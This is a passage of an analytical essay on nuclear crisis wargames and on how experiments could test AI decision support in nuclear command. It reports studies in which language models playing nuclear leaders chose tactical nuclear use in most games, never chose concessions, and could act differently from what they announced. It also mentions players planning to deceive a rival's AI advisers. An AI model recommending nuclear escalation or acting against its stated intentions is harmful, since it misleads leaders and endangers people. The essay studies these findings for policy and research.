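Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggressive behaviour to misplaced certainty. The briefing described exploits and vulnerabilities in almost the same words and with the same uncertainties, yet teams relied heavily on their own exploit and tended to play down the threat from their rival's. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned counterforce campaigns, which are attempts to disable or destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. Thirty-nine of these plans included a cyberattack on nuclear command and control, and 19 of the 39 combined it with other operations, such as air strikes or special forces raids.

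Much of this confidence was reasonable, because the researchers had told the teams that the exploit would probably work and that Other State was considering a nuclear attack. Teams without an exploit are better evidence of overconfidence, because their faith in cyber weapons predated the game. Their briefing said that they had no access to Other State's nuclear command and control, but just over 30 per cent of them still included a cyberattack on it in their second plan.

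The exploit was also stronger than any a government is likely to have. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that it would require an unusually centralised system with few backups. They chose an extreme case so that, if it had no effect, they could be confident that weaker cyber weapons wouldn't either. This makes the finding about vulnerability more persuasive, because even the prospect of losing their whole arsenal did not push teams into striking first. But it makes the finding about exploits less persuasive, because a general who can switch off the enemy's missiles may act more boldly than one who can only disrupt a few communication links for several hours. Pettyjohn told the Hoover audience that players in other games tend to treat cyberattacks as a "magic button", whereas real ones usually have brief and local effects.

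### What a scripted adversary leaves out

In their chapter on the wargamer's trilemma, Reddie, Goldblum and their colleagues object that teams play only one side of the International Crisis War Game. The adversary, Other State, follows a script, and nothing a team does in the first crisis changes the second. Real crises depend on how each side reacts to the other, and players may care less about decisions that have no consequences.

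The script does make the results easier to interpret. With a live opponent, one aggressive team could provoke a war in the first crisis while another negotiated a truce, and the two games would then pose different problems. Every team in the International Crisis War Game faced the same invasion, so the researchers could compare their plans directly, and they didn't need a referee to decide whether an attack had succeeded. But they measured only what teams intended to do. Crisis stability also depends on how the other side reacts, and the researchers couldn't observe whether Other State, finding its command systems under attack, would have given up or launched everything it had left.

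Tantalus players face live opponents, unlike players in Schneider's International Crisis War Game, but they act alone and compete for economic points, with no arsenal to lose. Tantalus can therefore show whether an explicit threat makes an individual abandon a planned attack, while Schneider's game can show whether access to an enemy's nuclear command system makes a cabinet more aggressive.

This difference explains an apparent contradiction between them. Booth and Reddie conclude that threats can deter cyberattacks, yet 92 per cent of Schneider's teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used their exploit in the second crisis, though they knew Other State could do the same to them. Those teams had received no warning about what would happen if they attacked Other State's command systems, and they believed a nuclear strike might be coming. In the first crisis, when less was at stake,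 teams with both used the exploit about half as often as teams with an exploit but no vulnerability.

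## What can this work say about AI in a nuclear crisis?

Goldblum's published experiments do not test AI, though she has argued for a way of testing it. The players of SIGNAL and Tantalus had no software advising them. Some teams in Schneider's International Crisis War Game planned to automate their nuclear launches, but they also made that choice without advice from software.

Goldblum and Reddie began their 2023 article with four questions that governments can't answer from past events. One was whether military planners should build decision support algorithms into nuclear command and control. They didn't answer it, but proposed comparing games played with and without the algorithms. They also listed AI among several technologies whose effects on war are almost undocumented. In *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming* (2024), Reddie still listed play between humans and machines as an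 open question.

### An experiment on AI advice

Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, proposes the same comparison for systems that recommend actions to leaders, since he expects humans to keep the final say over nuclear force in most cases. He worries that leaders will have less time to think and will trust a machine's output too readily (automation bias). He reports no games of his own, and neither his article nor Goldblum and Reddie's explains what the players would see.

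One workable version would give every player the same intelligence reports during a crisis: a rival has moved its missiles, a radar has stopped transmitting, a diplomat has offered talks. Players in the control games would see only these reports, while those in the treatment games would also see an algorithm's estimate of the chance of attack and its recommended response.

This treatment gives players extra advice and also makes a machine the source of it. If nuclear use rose, a human adviser who recommended force might have had the same effect. A third set of games could separate these effects by presenting identical advice as the work of human staff. A government thinking of replacing some of its analysts with software would care most about the difference between the human and machine versions.

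Researchers would also need to measure more than nuclear use. Tantalus records what players plan before they receive a threat, and an AI game could record what they plan before they see the algorithm's advice. In some games the algorithm would wrongly warn of an attack, and a player who had planned to wait but then fires has trusted it too much. The algorithm should also give some correct warnings, so that researchers can see whether players trust it too little and ignore them.

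If the algorithm raised nuclear use from 30 to 40 per cent of games, as in the hypothetical example of hypersonic weapons, researchers would again need about 356 games per condition. Three conditions would take 1,068 games, about two and a half times as many as in the SIGNAL analysis, with more than 3,200 player places to fill. Detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent would take only about 93 games per condition, but nobody knows in advance how large the effect will be. Studying changes of plan after a false warning would probably take fewer games, since each player could face several warnings in one game.

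### How accurate should the imaginary algorithm be?

At the Hoover Institution in 2025, Goldblum warned that designers must make assumptions about how a technology behaves. She and Schneider were discussing emerging technology in general, with cyber operations as their example, but the warning also applies to this experiment. An AI system for nuclear command may be secret or may not exist yet, so the designers have to decide how often the version in the game makes mistakes.

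How often a designer makes attacks occur in a game can also affect how much players trust an algorithm. Suppose an algorithm detects every real attack and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet rounds. If attacks came in one round out of a hundred, about five in six of its alarms would be false. But a game with so few attacks would be dull, so a designer might put one in every fourth round. Then 87 per cent of the alarms would be correct, and players would learn to trust an algorithm they should doubt in real life, where nuclear attacks are far rarer.

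Goldblum pointed out that making the technology behave randomly doesn't remove the problem, because the designer still chooses the odds. Following Schneider's approach of testing several assumptions, researchers could run games with an excellent algorithm, a useless one and one in between, and compare each with games that have no algorithm. On the figures above, the four conditions would need 1,424 games, or about 1,900 after a standard correction for making three comparisons. The games could show what people do if the technology works in a particular way but, as Schneider told the audience, not how it will work. Engineers would have to find out which of the three versions the real system resembles.

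### Experienced players and a rival's AI

The closest experiment with human players varied what they knew about an adversary's AI. *Algorithmic Stability* describes this experiment, a set of games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, ran in early 2023. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They made decisions for Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival.

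CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and put them in separate rooms. Both groups knew that Purple used AI in its military and intelligence services, but only one received an estimate of how Purple's AI compared with Green's. As in Schneider's game, the adversary followed a script. Purple first put pressure on the ally, then fired missiles at the ally's bases, and finally attacked Green's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields while threatening to use nuclear weapons.

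In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. CSIS found no significant difference in how forceful the choices were between players who knew about Purple's AI and players who didn't. Those who knew did pick more of the mildest options (10 against 4), because they expected Purple's systems to notice weak signals. Those who didn't know picked more options of medium force (23 against 14) to see how Purple would react. The published percentages imply about 39 choices in each group, so a few players with strong preferences could have produced these gaps.

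The only significant difference came in the last round, when players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI chose more aggressive conventional attacks. They argued that a strong attack would make up for what they did not know and stop the crisis from getting worse. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The games cannot support this, because Purple had AI in both groups. They compare players who knew about a rival's AI with players who did not, and CSIS recommends adding a condition in which the rival has none. With only 14 or 15 players in each group, the researchers would also probably have missed any difference smaller than about 50 percentage points in a yes-or-no choice. Players discussed the crisis in their rooms, so one persuasive person could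 have swayed a whole group. I think the result on conventional attacks is a good reason to run a larger experiment.

A later exercise had more participants but no control group. More than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society groups in Washington worked through a scenario about AI in nuclear command, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025). Such an exercise can reveal dangers that nobody had thought of, but it can't show how much AI changes the chance of escalation.

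### When language models play both sides

SIGNAL's developers planned for machine players early on. Vu reported that records of human play could be used to train autonomous players to follow similar strategies, and *Experimental Wargaming for Examining Strategic Impact of Emergent Capabilities* (Whetzel, 2020) listed an interface that let AI agents play with or against people. An agent that behaved identically in every game would make a useful opponent, because any differences between games would then come from the humans. The published comparison of nuclear weapons, however, used human players.

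More recent studies have used no human players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do, then chose an action from a range of options running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

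GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline but in only 17 per cent of the others. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the games with deadlines also had different stories. To isolate the deadline's effect, he would need to run the same scenario with and without one.

Two papers offer competing explanations for why models escalate. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the training data. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about backing down, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect the goals that designers give the models. Their AI players avoided war in a border crisis, and again after one side, Red, received tactical nuclear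 weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right. Their models also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list. A better test would be to run the same models with and without an assigned goal, and with and without a list of moves, many times in each combination. This would be far easier than recruiting thousands of people. But both explanations could be true, since a model may have learned from its training data that a leader with a goal should threaten people to achieve it.

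In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) show how much the format of a test matters. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, but every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of games of that length. This is less than half the rate Payne found for GPT-5.2, so the length of the games cannot fully explain the difference between the studies.

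The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this may reflect real differences in strategy. They have no human answers to the same questions, so they can't tell whether the models are more warlike than people.

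*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses shifted with changes to the scenario. Schneider's team is comparing models built on Chinese-language text with American experts who play China, though she admits that nobody can say which is closer to Xi Jinping's thinking.

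Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models and cannot replace the study of human judgement. They are right, so Payne's results can't fill the gap Goldblum identified. The results would still matter if a leader asked a model for advice, because tests of models can show what advice the leader is likely to get. Games with people can show what the leader does with it, and researchers could combine the two methods by giving human players advice from a real model. They would have to sample the model's answers many times, because in a quarter of cases the same question might produce a nuclear recommendation for one player and a non-nuclear one for another.

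Panda and Reddie would rather use models to write scenarios, help staff judge unusual moves and analyse notes after a game. They also suggest that a model could help players think through an adversary's likely responses. In an experiment, this help would be a treatment, and researchers would have to compare players who had it with players who didn't to find out whether it made players more cautious.

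### What governments could learn

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi, treats the US–Chinese agreement as only a starting point.

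These promises don't cover what software may tell the person in charge, or how much time that person has to question it. Rautenbach cites Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of targets in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers said that people sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male, and nothing else, before approving a strike. Their account is largely unverified, but it describes a process in which a human makes every decision while contributing almost nothing to it.

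Experiments could help governments write rules that prevent this. In some games, leaders would see the algorithm's recommendation immediately. In others, they would first have to write down their own assessment. If the second group resisted false warnings more often without ignoring more real ones, that would be a good argument for requiring leaders to record their assessment first. A defence ministry could also test a particular product this way before deploying it, with its own officers as players. It would have to repeat the test after major updates, since Jensen and colleagues' findings apply only to the versions they studied.

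Researchers could also study crisis communication. If the CSIS result holds up, a country could make its rivals less aggressive by telling them how it uses AI. But CSIS's better-informed players also discussed how to deceive the algorithms that advised Purple's leaders. A government that reveals how its AI works may therefore help an enemy fool that AI, much as making a specific cyber threat helps the target defend itself. Researchers could vary how much each side discloses and measure the effects on both aggression and deception.

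The United States cannot learn from a wargame whether China is keeping its promise, or how often a secret warning system fails. A wargame also cannot determine how much extra risk of nuclear war is acceptable in return for faster warning. Even if software made fewer mistakes than human players in an experiment, governments could still insist on human control because they want someone to be answerable for the decision.
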